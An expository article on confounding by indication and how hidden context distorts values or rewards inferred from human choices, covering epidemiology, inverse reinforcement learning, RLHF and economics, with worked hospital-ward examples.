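# Confounding by indication when values are inferred from human choices

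## Confounding by indication and learning from choices

Confounding by indication is a bias in estimates of an action's effect that arises when the reason for choosing the action also affects the outcome. The name comes from medicine, where an indication is a clinical reason to give a treatment. Doctors treat people who are ill, and ill people do worse than healthy ones, so simply comparing treated and untreated people can make a useful drug look dangerous. StatsChat's *Confounding by indication* (2013) gives a case from Seattle, where elderly people on blood-pressure drugs had about 20% more heart attacks than those not taking them, although randomised trials show the drugs cut heart attacks by about 20%.

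The same problem arises wherever a system learns from people's choices. The decision-maker is the person whose choices make up the data, and the learner is the system that infers values, effects or a way of acting from those choices. The decision-maker usually knew more than the data contain. A hospital database shows that a doctor ordered a drug, but may not show that the patient looked grey and could not finish a sentence. A shop's log shows a purchase, but not that it was a present. Hidden context is information that the decision-maker used but the learner's data leave out. It can mislead a learner about what an action does, which is the error that concerns epidemiologists. It can also mislead a learner about what the person wanted. Epidemiologists seldom worry about this second error because they can normally assume that the doctor wanted the patient to live.

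### The definition and its history

A confounder is a common cause of an action and its outcome, which makes the two correlate beyond any effect of the action. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, list three properties of a confounder. It must be a risk factor for the outcome, it must be associated with the treatment, and it must not be a step between the treatment and the outcome. High blood pressure is a risk factor for heart attacks, but if the drug under study raises blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure removes part of the effect the investigator wants to measure.

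*Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva-Escobar and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding by indication as occurring when the clinical reason for a treatment also predicts the outcome. The reason can be something other than the disease the drug treats. Hammad and colleagues describe COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that patients prone to stomach bleeding are more likely to get. Those patients bleed more anyway, so the drug can appear to cause the bleeding. The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* points to flu vaccine studies in which the vaccinated people had fewer other illnesses to begin with, so the vaccine got credit for their better health.

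*Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2022) notes that confounding by indication is in theory ordinary confounding, but that in practice the indication is complex, varies between patients and is hard to measure. Grobbee and Hoes (1997), in *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension*, explain that sensible prescribing makes the problem worse, because a good doctor treats the neediest patients first. If two patients look equally ill in the records and only one gets the drug, that patient probably needed it more, for reasons that weren't recorded. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, attributes the difficulty to the fact that the choice of treatment depends on a professional's own judgement of the individual patient's prognosis.

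The idea of confounding is much older than the name. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, find it in John Stuart Mill's treatise on logic and in the work of the statistician Udny Yule, who called it "fictitious association". As far as Vandenbroucke (2002), in *The history of confounding*, could tell, the statistician R.A. Fisher was the first to apply the word "confounding" to research design, in a 1937 book. Fisher used it for a deliberate technique in agricultural trials, where he mixed the effects he cared about with complicated interactions that he expected to be negligible. By 1959 the social scientist Leslie Kish was using the word for a fault. In the same year Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered an objection to the evidence on smoking, raised by Fisher among others, that some underlying constitution might cause both lung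 cancer and the urge to smoke. They showed that such a factor would need an even larger effect on lung cancer than the tenfold difference it was supposed to explain, and they challenged the doubters to produce one.

The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen introduced the term "confounding by indication" in a 1983 paper that argued for randomised trials. His argument relied on the difference between intended and unintended effects. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to prevent strokes, so the patients most likely to have a stroke are also the most likely to get the drugs. Some of these drugs cause a dry cough, but high blood pressure does not, so the reason for prescribing does little to distort a comparison of how often treated and untreated patients cough. Confounding is therefore worst for the outcomes people had in mind when they chose, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer people's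 aims from their choices. By 1996 the term was familiar enough for Alexander Walker to use it alone as the title of an editorial in the journal *Epidemiology*. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* (Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras, 2019) reviewed 117 articles on bias in such databases and found confounding by indication in 38, more than any other form of confounding.

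### A ward with 1,000 patients

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A ward has 600 severe cases and 400 mild ones. Its doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment cuts the death rate from 60% to 40% in severe cases and from 5% to 2.5% in mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
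| Severe (600) | 540 | 216 (40%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Mild (400) | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 360 | 18 (5%) |
| All (1,000) | 580 | 217 (37.4%) | 420 | 54 (12.9%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in every row above the bottom one, but an analyst who has only the bottom row finds that treated patients die almost three times as often as untreated ones.

Epidemiologists draw this situation as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from treatment to death and represents the effect of treatment. Two more run from severity, one to treatment and one to death, because sicker patients are more likely to be treated and more likely to die. These two arrows create a second connection between treatment and death, which runs backwards from treatment to severity and then forwards to death. Baumeister and colleagues use the standard name for such a connection, a backdoor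 path. The correlation in the bottom row of the table combines the effect of treatment with the association created by the backdoor path.

The probability of death among patients whom doctors chose to treat, written P(death | treated), answers a question about observation. It averages the two death rates using the mix of patients who actually got treatment, and 540 of those 580, or 93.1%, were severe:

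P(death | treated) = 0.40 × 0.931 + 0.025 × 0.069 = 0.374

The probability of death if someone from outside sets the treatment for everyone, written P(death | do(treat)), answers a question about intervention. Setting the treatment deletes the arrow from severity to treatment, because the doctors' judgement no longer has any say. The average then uses the mix of patients in the whole ward:

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.025 × 0.40 = 0.25

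P(death | do(not treat)) = 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.38

So 25% of patients would die if everyone were treated, and 38% if no one were. Treatment lowers mortality by 13 percentage points, but in the raw comparison it appears to raise mortality by 24.6 points.

The treatment appears harmful because the doctors chose patients who were already more likely to die. Without treatment, 326 of the 580 chosen patients would have died, or 56.2%, compared with 12.9% of the patients the doctors did not treat, a difference of 43.3 points. Treatment lowered the chosen patients' death rate by 18.8 points. The remaining difference, 24.6 points after rounding, is the apparent harm.

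The same bottom row would appear for a ward where all 1,000 patients are equally ill, doctors assign treatment at random, and treatment raises the risk of death from 12.9% to 37.4%. Without data on severity, an analyst could not tell a life-saving treatment from a lethal one, even with unlimited patients from either ward. Statisticians say that the effect is not identifiable from such data.

When the data include severity, the analyst can compare patients of the same severity within each row and then average over the ward, as in the two do(...) calculations. According to Grobbee and Hoes, doing this in a real study requires the investigator to know everything that went into the doctors' decisions, measure it precisely enough, and have enough patients to adjust for all of it. The ward example looks easy because the doctors' decisions depend on a single two-valued variable. A randomised trial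 has none of these requirements, because chance decides who gets the treatment and so no arrow runs from severity to treatment.

### Choices as evidence of what people want

Engineers still have a good reason to learn from human choices, because specifying a machine's goal by hand tends to go badly. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. The alternative is to infer the goal from people's behaviour, or to copy the behaviour without inferring a goal. Four families of methods do this, and they differ in what they use as evidence.

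Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of what a decision-maker is taken to want, from that person's observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy, a rule that says which action to take in each situation; IRL starts with the policy and works back. To do so it needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the usual candidates are perfect optimality, Boltzmann-rationality and a relative of it called causal entropy maximisation. Boltzmann-rationality is a noisy-choice model, in which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. If option *a* has reward R(*a*), the probability of choosing it is

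P(*a*) = exp(β R(*a*)) / Σ exp(β R(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the options *b* and the number β says how reliably the person picks the better one. For decisions that unfold over time, the expected total of later rewards takes the place of R. The evidence in IRL is thus what a person did, set against what else the person could have done in the same situation. The learner has to know what that situation was, and hidden context is a part of the situation that it does not know. A good fit to the choices offers little reassurance. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about IRL, warn that machine learning is good at predicting the signals it observes and much less dependable on the unobserved quantities in its models, and a person's preferences are among the unobserved quantities.

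Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations, without trying to infer what the expert wants. In its simplest form, it predicts what the expert would do in a given situation and treats the demonstrated action as the right answer. This is reasonable as long as the learner's inputs include whatever the expert was reacting to.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training language models, and its evidence is people's judgements of a model's outputs. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that reproduces these picks, usually on the assumption that

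P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the noisy-choice formula with two options and β set to 1. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The rater's action is the pick, and the hidden context is whatever lay behind it: a fact the rater happened to know, a guess about what the user needed, a deadline.

Recommender systems choose which products, films or posts to show someone. They rely mostly on clicks, purchases and minutes watched, which people don't usually mean as expressions of preference, and occasionally on explicit ratings. Typically a model predicts how a person would respond to each item and ranks the items accordingly. Unlike on the ward, each entry in these logs reflects two choices, the platform's and the user's, because people can only click on what the system has shown them. Either choice may have been made for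 reasons that the log omits.

### What a learner can get wrong

In the ward, leaving out severity can cause a wrong belief about what the treatment does, a wrong inference about what the doctors wanted, and a bad policy. These mistakes often occur together, but they can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The wrong belief about the action is a familiar error in epidemiology. The treatment appears to raise mortality by 24.6 percentage points when it actually lowers it by 13. A randomised trial would correct this error.

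The trial result would not explain the doctors' choices, though. Suppose a learner knows from the trial that treatment lowers mortality from 38% to 25% on average, but has no data on severity. It then observes doctors withholding this life-saving treatment from 420 of 1,000 patients, with no visible pattern. An IRL method would have to attribute this to something else, such as a strong aversion to treating or a good deal of randomness in the doctors' choices. The doctors were actually treating the sickest patients first, which no reward function that ignores severity can express. A learner that also lacked the trial result and took the raw death rates at face value would infer that the doctors gave 580 people a treatment that made them more likely to die.

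A learner can arrive at a bad policy by copying the doctors or by calculating from their data. An imitation learner without severity data can reproduce only the doctors' overall treatment rate, so it treats 58% of severe and mild patients alike. Under the doctors, 271 patients died. Under the imitation learner, about 305 would die with the same number of treatments, because it no longer directs them to the patients who benefit most. A learner that acted on the raw death rates would treat nobody, and 380 would die. A learner with the trial result but no severity data would treat everybody, and 250 would die. That is the fewest deaths of the four policies, even though this learner has no information about why the doctors withheld treatment. Whether its policy is better than the doctors' depends on their reasons. If the treatment has painful side effects, or there is only enough for 580 people,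 the doctors may have been right to withhold it from some patients, and the learner lacks important information.

Two other problems resemble hidden context but call for different remedies. In one, the decision-maker lacks information that the learner has. Suppose the ward's doctors treat only one mild case in ten, although treatment halves the risk of death in mild cases too, perhaps because nobody has told them about this benefit. A learner that has the trial data, and assumes the doctors have it as well, will infer that they care little about patients with mild disease. Even a complete record of every patient, including severity, would not prevent this error, because the learner is mistaken about what the doctors believe. Steinhardt and Evans describe the task of IRL as inferring both preferences and beliefs, and they include beliefs to cover cases like this one.

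The other problem is a learner that relies on an irrelevant feature it can see. The post *Problems with learning values from observation* imagines that happiness depends only on the amount of a brain chemical, "Utopamine", and that a person smiles only when the level passes 3 parts per million. A learner that observes both the chemical and the smile, and tries to predict how happy people say they are, may attribute some of the happiness to the smile, even though no relevant variable is hidden. This mistake also requires noisy data or a poorly chosen model, because with exact measurements and the right equation the learner would give the smile no weight. A cruder version could occur on the ward if nurses put a yellow wristband on each patient after the doctor orders treatment, and the database records the wristbands. An imitation learner could then match the doctors' decisions perfectly by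 treating whoever wears one, but it would have no basis for deciding whether to treat a new patient, who would not have a wristband yet. Removing the wristband variable would fix this problem, whereas a learner misled by hidden context needs a variable it never had.

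## How hidden information distorts an inferred reward

The noisy-choice model can turn the ward's treatment rate into an estimate of how much the doctors mind their patients dying. Suppose a learner assumes that the doctors care only about death, so that the reward of each option is a weight *w* times the probability of death under that option. A negative *w* means that the doctors try to prevent deaths, and a positive *w* means that they seek them. With two options and β set to 1, the probability of treating is

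P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w × D)),

where D is the change in the probability of death that treatment causes. Rearranging gives

ln(P(treat) / P(not treat)) = w × D.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of treatment. The doctors treat 58% of patients, so it equals ln(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32. The learner divides this number by D to find the weight, so the weight it infers depends on the value it uses for D.

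### Three fits to one ward

A learner that uses the raw death rates without adjustment sets D to +0.246, the apparent harm, and gets w = 0.32 / 0.246 = +1.3. It therefore infers that the doctors want their patients to die. Taken literally, this weight implies that they would give a lethal drug to 79% of patients who were otherwise certain to live.

Suppose instead that the learner has the result of a randomised trial but no data on severity. Now D is −0.13, the true average effect, and w = 0.32 / −0.13 = −2.5. The sign is right, but the doctors still seem to care only weakly about preventing deaths. With this weight, they would withhold a perfect cure from 8% of patients who were otherwise certain to die.

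A learner that also sees severity has two treatment rates to work with, and this lets it estimate a second quantity. Call it *b*, the burden of treatment: side effects, cost, and anything else that counts for or against treating regardless of whether the patient lives. The doctors treat 90% of severe cases, where the log-odds are ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and treatment cuts the risk of death by 20 points. They treat 10% of mild cases, where the log-odds are −2.20 and treatment cuts the risk by 2.5 points:

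−0.20w + b = 2.20

−0.025w + b = −2.20

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives −0.175w = 4.39 (before rounding), so w = −25.1. Substituting w into either equation gives b = −2.8. These doctors care about death ten times as much as the trial result alone suggested, and they also dislike treating people for little benefit. They are as likely as not to treat when treatment lowers the risk of death by about 11 percentage points (2.8 / 25.1).

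All three fits reproduce the overall treatment rate of 58% exactly, but their predictions differ when conditions change. The last column of the table gives the share of patients who would get a new drug that is as burdensome as the old one and lowers every patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points.

| What the learner uses | Weight on death | Burden of treatment | Predicted use of the new drug |
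| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw death rates | +1.3 | Left out | 48% |
| True average effect | −2.5 | Left out | 53% |
| True effects and severity | −25.1 | −2.8 | 17% |

The first two learners leave out the burden because each has only one equation, which cannot determine two unknowns. For the learner with the trial result, the equation would be −0.13w + b = 0.32. It is satisfied by a weight of −2.5 with no burden, a weight of zero with a slight fondness for treating (b = +0.32), or a weight of −25.1 with a burden of −2.9, which is close to the truth. The data don't favour any of these pairs over the others. The learner with the raw death rates has a worse problem, because it would go wrong even if it were given the correct weight on death. It would have to set b to +6.5 and infer that the doctors, besides strongly disliking death, strongly like treating people for its own sake.

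Severity solves the problem here because it separates patients who benefit a lot from those who benefit a little, but this works only for two unknowns. To also allow for a shortage of beds, a learner would need further variation in the data, such as days when the ward was full.

### Different wants, error or hidden context

Even with severity in the data, some choices remain unexplained. The doctors left 10% of the severe cases untreated and treated 10% of the mild ones. They may have wanted different things, made mistakes, or responded to something nobody recorded.

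Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which hidden information makes correct decisions look like mistakes. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest, who have high blood pressure. The doctors always pick the right treatment, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Ordinary IRL therefore infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. The noisy-choice formula gives B an advantage of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, for every patient. A machine that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including the quarter of patients who need A.

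Other IRL methods would explain the same data by supposing that the doctors want different things. Benac and colleagues describe these methods as inferring several reward functions or several types of decision-maker, so the methods might divide the doctors into those who favour A and those who favour B. The right response depends on the explanation. If the choices are mistakes, the hospital should correct its doctors. If the doctors want different things, somebody has to decide whose wishes count. If the doctors were reading a blood-pressure monitor, the hospital should leave them alone and fix its database. Looking at each doctor's choices separately would make two groups with different preferences implausible if every doctor split 75 to 25, but it would not help distinguish error from hidden context.

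Economists have long tended to attribute seemingly random choices to hidden context. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. They find the same formula in both, but the two fields explain the apparent randomness differently. Someone who maximises a reward will almost always have a single best action, so choices that look random need explaining. One widely used machine-learning approach adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward, which makes random choice optimal. Econometricians instead assume that the person saw more than the analyst did, and that the choices would look deterministic to anyone with the same information.

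Interpreting the noise as unrecorded information, as economists do, does not by itself correct the estimate. The noisy-choice formula holds if the unrecorded influences are unrelated to what the action does. Here one of those influences is severity, which determines whether treatment saves 20 patients in 100 or 2.5. Much of what the learner with the trial result counts as noise is the doctors' concern about death, directed at the patients whom treatment can help, so the learner's estimated weight on death is ten times too small.

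Benac and colleagues say that whether to attribute a seemingly poor decision to error or to hidden context depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors. They trust the doctors and measure how much missing information that trust requires. Trusting people completely is a problem because, as they point out, a hidden variable that encoded every action in advance would make any behaviour look optimal.

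Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, formalizes this problem for people who decide on the basis of a forecast, such as judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Without further assumptions, some combination of preferences and private information can explain any pattern of decisions, so nobody can show that a judge forecasts badly. Two assumptions make a test possible. The first is that some facts about a defendant, such as a history of missed court dates, affect the judge's decision only through the forecast. The second is a limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, which Rambachan derives from the near-random assignment of judges to cases in New York City. A judge fails the test by releasing a group of defendants who miss court more often than the limit allows for some detained group. At least 20%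 of the city's judges failed it on cases from 2008 to 2013.

That result still lets us say that judges make errors, but only if we assume something about what they want. *Revealed Information* (2024) handles a record with even less information, in which the analyst knows only how often a judge grants bail, not which defendants later reoffended. Its method can identify which combinations of preferences and prior beliefs would fit that frequency if the judge had some information about risk. The result is a set of possible judges, and the record cannot narrow that set further.

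### Why a good fit does not settle it

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains that maximising predictive accuracy on more and more data leads to the correct parameters if the model can represent the true process and some technical conditions hold. If the model cannot represent that process, the parameters that predict best may have little to do with what they are supposed to measure. A learner that predicts human choices well may therefore still infer the wrong reward, even with plenty of data, because the variable labelled "the utility function" in its model may not match anybody's utility.

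In Steinhardt's example, a shop sells drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data leave out the temperature. A model fitted to the purchases could go wrong in several ways. It may attribute the preference to a recorded variable that correlates with warm weather. It may assign more uncertainty to what customers like, to account for the unexplained variation. Or it may place the drinks' utilities closer together, so that small random influences can change the choice. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these errors in practice.

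In the ward example, the utilities move closer together because the learner with the trial result explains the doctors' apparently erratic behaviour by giving death a small weight. The ward could also produce false credit. If nurses put the sickest patients in beds near their station and the database recorded bed numbers, a learner that lacked data on severity might infer that doctors value treating people in those beds.

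Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred reward by its predictions across many situations, including ones that did not occur, and gives timber auctions as an example. An official who wants to redesign an auction needs to know what the bidders value, because their behaviour under the old rules may not predict their behaviour under the new ones. The new drug in the table tests the three fits in the same way. They agree on the past, but at most one can be right about the drug. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a model to pass such tests, since the data rarely include situations that didn't happen.

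A learner without the ward's severity data cannot tell from the fit that its model is wrong, because each of its candidate rewards already accounts for the 58% perfectly. A reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learner would not persist with a bad model, and would look for something better than a straight line if the data curved. This is a fair point about curves, where the misfit is visible. On the ward, the most the learner could do is consider that severity might matter and become less sure of its answer.

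Steinhardt and Evans add that predictive accuracy can be a weak guide to a person's values even when the data contain the relevant evidence. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the first. Training for accuracy would then select the first model, which has the person's values backwards.

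### Inferring what people believed

A learner can also credit people with knowledge they lacked, such as doctors who had not been told that treatment helps mild cases. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the walker has full knowledge infers a taste for walking, because nobody who knew the café was closed would go there for coffee. In another example, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each possibility implies a different preference.

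The natural remedy is to infer beliefs and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person by four unknowns: what they want, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount the future, and how noisy their choices are. For each possible combination, the program works out how likely the observed actions would be and multiplies that by the combination's prior probability, which is how plausible it was before anyone saw the actions. This gives a probability for every combination rather than a single best guess.

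In one scenario from Evans and colleagues, a person takes a roundabout route past a closed Noodle Shop and eats at a Vegetarian Cafe. The route is best explained by a liking for noodles if the person was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if they thought it was closed. The program therefore infers that the belief and the preference are linked, without settling either. It also allows for a third possibility, that the person took the long way round to avoid walking past a tempting Donut Store. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same route in their own words, the three explanations people gave most often matched the three the program rated most likely.

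The paper's other comparison with human judgement is less impressive. In three episodes, a person ate at the donut chain twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, with temptation as the explanation for the donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also an imperfect standard, because the judges might be wrong too, and the paper names finding a better standard as a priority.

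Psychologists have tested the idea more thoroughly, under the name Bayesian theory of mind. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. The student sees a Korean food truck nearby, walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and comes back to the Korean one. Most viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears. The model reaches this conclusion with Bayes' rule:

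P(beliefs, wants, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, wants) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, wants, situation)

From right to left, the model's terms represent what is plausible in advance, what the student could see from where he stood, how he would update his beliefs after seeing it, and how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to act as he did.

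Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates of what the student wanted had a correlation of 0.91 with people's average judgements, and its estimates of what he believed had a correlation of 0.78. Baker and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are. Its correlation for beliefs was about zero, as expected, but its correlation for wants also fell, to 0.72. Being wrong about what someone knows makes inferences about their preferences worse, even for an observer who only wants to know the preferences.

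A second experiment comes closer to the problem of hidden context. The viewers could not see where three food carts stood, and had to work it out from the route of someone who could. Their inferences were close to the model's, with a correlation of 0.91. An observer can therefore recover some hidden context from behaviour. On the ward, anyone who knew the doctors' habits and the mix of patients could look at a treated patient and say, with 93% confidence, that the case was severe. But the experimenters told the viewers which food the person liked best, and a learner of values lacks that information. The first experiment also left only one thing to infer, because the viewers could see the trucks and had to work out only what the person wanted. A learner on the ward without severity data has to infer both what the doctors value and how severe each case was.

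In that position, the inference depends heavily on what the learner believed beforehand. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If the learner already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it can conclude that he made a mistake. If it knows nothing about Ben, joint inference represents its uncertainty accurately but can't reduce it, which is still better than inferring that he likes anchovies. Some recent methods don't use joint inference. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers a separate reward for each of several interacting agents, first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then takes those estimates as given.

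### Manski's case for asking people

Economists faced this problem long before it came up for machines. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that when people act on partial information, their choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists usually assumed that people's expectations were correct, which left only preferences to infer. Manski thinks this assumption has greatly reduced the field's credibility.

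Manski's clearest example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people like to be fair. Manski works out what two kinds of proposer would do under three beliefs about the chance of acceptance. A selfish proposer cares only about the money they keep, and a fair-minded one gives equal weight to both players' payoffs.

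| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | One quarter | One half |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | One half | One half |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of everything | One half | Two thirds |

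The selfish proposer in the bottom row expects the other player to accept a share *x* with probability *x*. The proposer keeps 1 − *x* if the offer is accepted, so the expected gain is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half. Four of the six types offer an even split, two of them out of pure self-interest. Someone who observes an even split without knowing what the proposer expected cannot tell whether the proposer was selfish or fair.

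Manski's other example concerns students deciding whether to go to college. Suppose abler students gain more from a degree, but students ignore their own ability when they estimate the gain. A researcher who assumes they consider it may find that the students with the most to gain are no more likely to enrol, and conclude that students don't care about the returns to education. The researcher's mistake about what information the students used has led to a mistake about their preferences.

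Assuming that people are rational does not remove the problem. Manski notes that rational expectations are correct *given the information a person has*, so the researcher still needs to know what that information was. He also doubts the assumption is plausible. If labour economists cannot agree on the returns to a degree, teenagers probably don't know them either. Later economists have tried to do without the assumption. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) uses a model in which a person may know exactly what each option is worth, know nothing beyond a prior guess, or be anywhere in between.

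Manski concludes that the study of such decisions "cannot prosper on choice data alone", and that researchers should ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. Economists had long distrusted such answers, but he found little evidence to justify their distrust. Survey respondents are as willing to give a percentage as to answer vaguer questions, and they use the whole scale from 0 to 100, usually rounding to the nearest 5.

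On the ward this could work well. Suppose each doctor, before deciding, wrote down the patient's chance of dying with treatment and without it. The difference is D as the doctor saw it. The learner could then fit the weight of −25.1 and the burden of −2.8 without a column for severity. It would also be protected against doctors who were wrong about the treatment, because a doctor's choice depends on the effect the doctor expects. This relies on the doctors reporting the chances they really believe, and on the reward depending on nothing else that varies from patient to patient.

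### When uncertainty helps

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that, in one important setting, people's choices reveal more when they are less certain, though the examples so far might suggest the opposite. They consider a person who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision that will turn out to be right or wrong, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. In this problem, which they call inverse decision theory, the goal is to infer how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes.

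Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the patient is having a heart attack with probability *q*, the expected loss is *c*(1 − *q*) from treating and (1 − *c*)*q* from not treating. Treating is at least as good when *q* ≥ *c*. The learner can therefore infer the doctor's values from the threshold, the level of risk at which the doctor starts to treat.

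This works only if there are doubtful cases. If the tests are always conclusive, *q* is either 0 or 1, and every doctor treats exactly the patients who are having heart attacks. A doctor who dreads missing one and a doctor who dreads needless treatment then behave identically, and no amount of data will tell them apart. With doubtful cases, Laidlaw and Russell show that the learner can find *c* to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

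m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where *p* measures how common cases near the threshold are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs about 740.

To do this, the learner must calculate *q* for each patient, which requires the information the doctor saw. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the learner has this information and knows how the observations relate to heart attacks in general. They allow for doctors who use less information than the learner has, such as one too rushed to look at anything but blood pressure and heart rate. Under certain conditions, the learner can still recover *c* exactly, even if it does not know which information the doctor ignored. They do not allow for a doctor who uses information the learner lacks.

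Suppose, as an invented example, that patients who look grey have a 50% chance of a heart attack and all others have a 10% chance, whatever their records show, and that the records leave out how patients looked. The doctor's *c* is 0.45, so the doctor treats only the grey patients. Among patients with a recorded risk of 20%, a quarter must be grey, so the learner sees the doctor treat 25% of them. At a recorded risk of 35%, the doctor treats 62.5%. No threshold on the recorded risk fits this pattern. If the learner attributes the mixture to noise, it will place the threshold at a recorded risk of 30%, where the doctor treats half the patients.

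The learner therefore infers that the doctor considers a needless treatment 0.43 times as bad as a missed heart attack, when the true figure is 0.82. It would infer the same figure for any doctor whose *c* is between 0.10 and 0.50, since they would all treat the same patients. A learner that had data on which patients looked grey would correctly infer that *c* is in that range, but could not narrow it further.

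## What can be proved about learning from better-informed people

A learner that cannot work out what a doctor values may still do as well as the doctor by copying. Copying skips the step that failed in the heart-attack example, but the learner still needs enough information for its copied behaviour to have the same results as the doctor's. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out how much information is enough for a single decision.

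### When copying is enough

In their setting an expert takes an action X, which affects an outcome Y. The outcome measures how well things went, but the learner never observes it and does not know what counts as success. The learner has records of the action and of some other variables, and a causal graph that includes the hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute from these a policy π for which

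P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

in every possible world that fits the graph. Outcomes then have the same distribution whether the learner or the expert is acting.

They prove that this is possible if and only if the learner has access to a set of variables Z that blocks every backdoor path between the action X and the outcome Y, meaning that among cases with the same values of Z, the action is connected to the outcome only through its own effects. The learner then copies the frequencies P(X | Z).

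In the ward example, conditioning on severity blocks the only backdoor path, so a learner that observes severity can copy the doctors and get the same results. If the learner can't observe it, about 34 more patients die. Hidden context makes copying worse only if something other than the action links it to the outcome. For example, if the doctors ignored severity and treated the patients nearest the drug cupboard, a learner that doesn't know where patients are could match the doctors' death rate by treating the same share of patients at random, because distance from the cupboard doesn't affect survival except through treatment.

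The learner doesn't need the expert's own inputs either. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, which a learner with only cameras cannot hear. In this example, a horn sounds when an odd number of three positions (ahead, behind and to the side) contain a car. A learner that can see all three positions can work out when the horn sounds and match the driver perfectly. Without a side camera, it does no better than chance whatever policy it follows.

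If the criterion is not met, copying fails in at least one world that fits the graph, but it may still work in the actual one. Zhang and colleagues show that the numbers in the data sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone does not. They also show that matching an expert is a different problem from learning what an action does. In one of their examples, a learner that could observe outcomes could calculate the action's effect exactly, despite a hidden confounder. Yet every policy open to the learner succeeds half the time, while the expert always succeeds, because the expert knows when to act and the learner cannot work that out from the average effect of acting.

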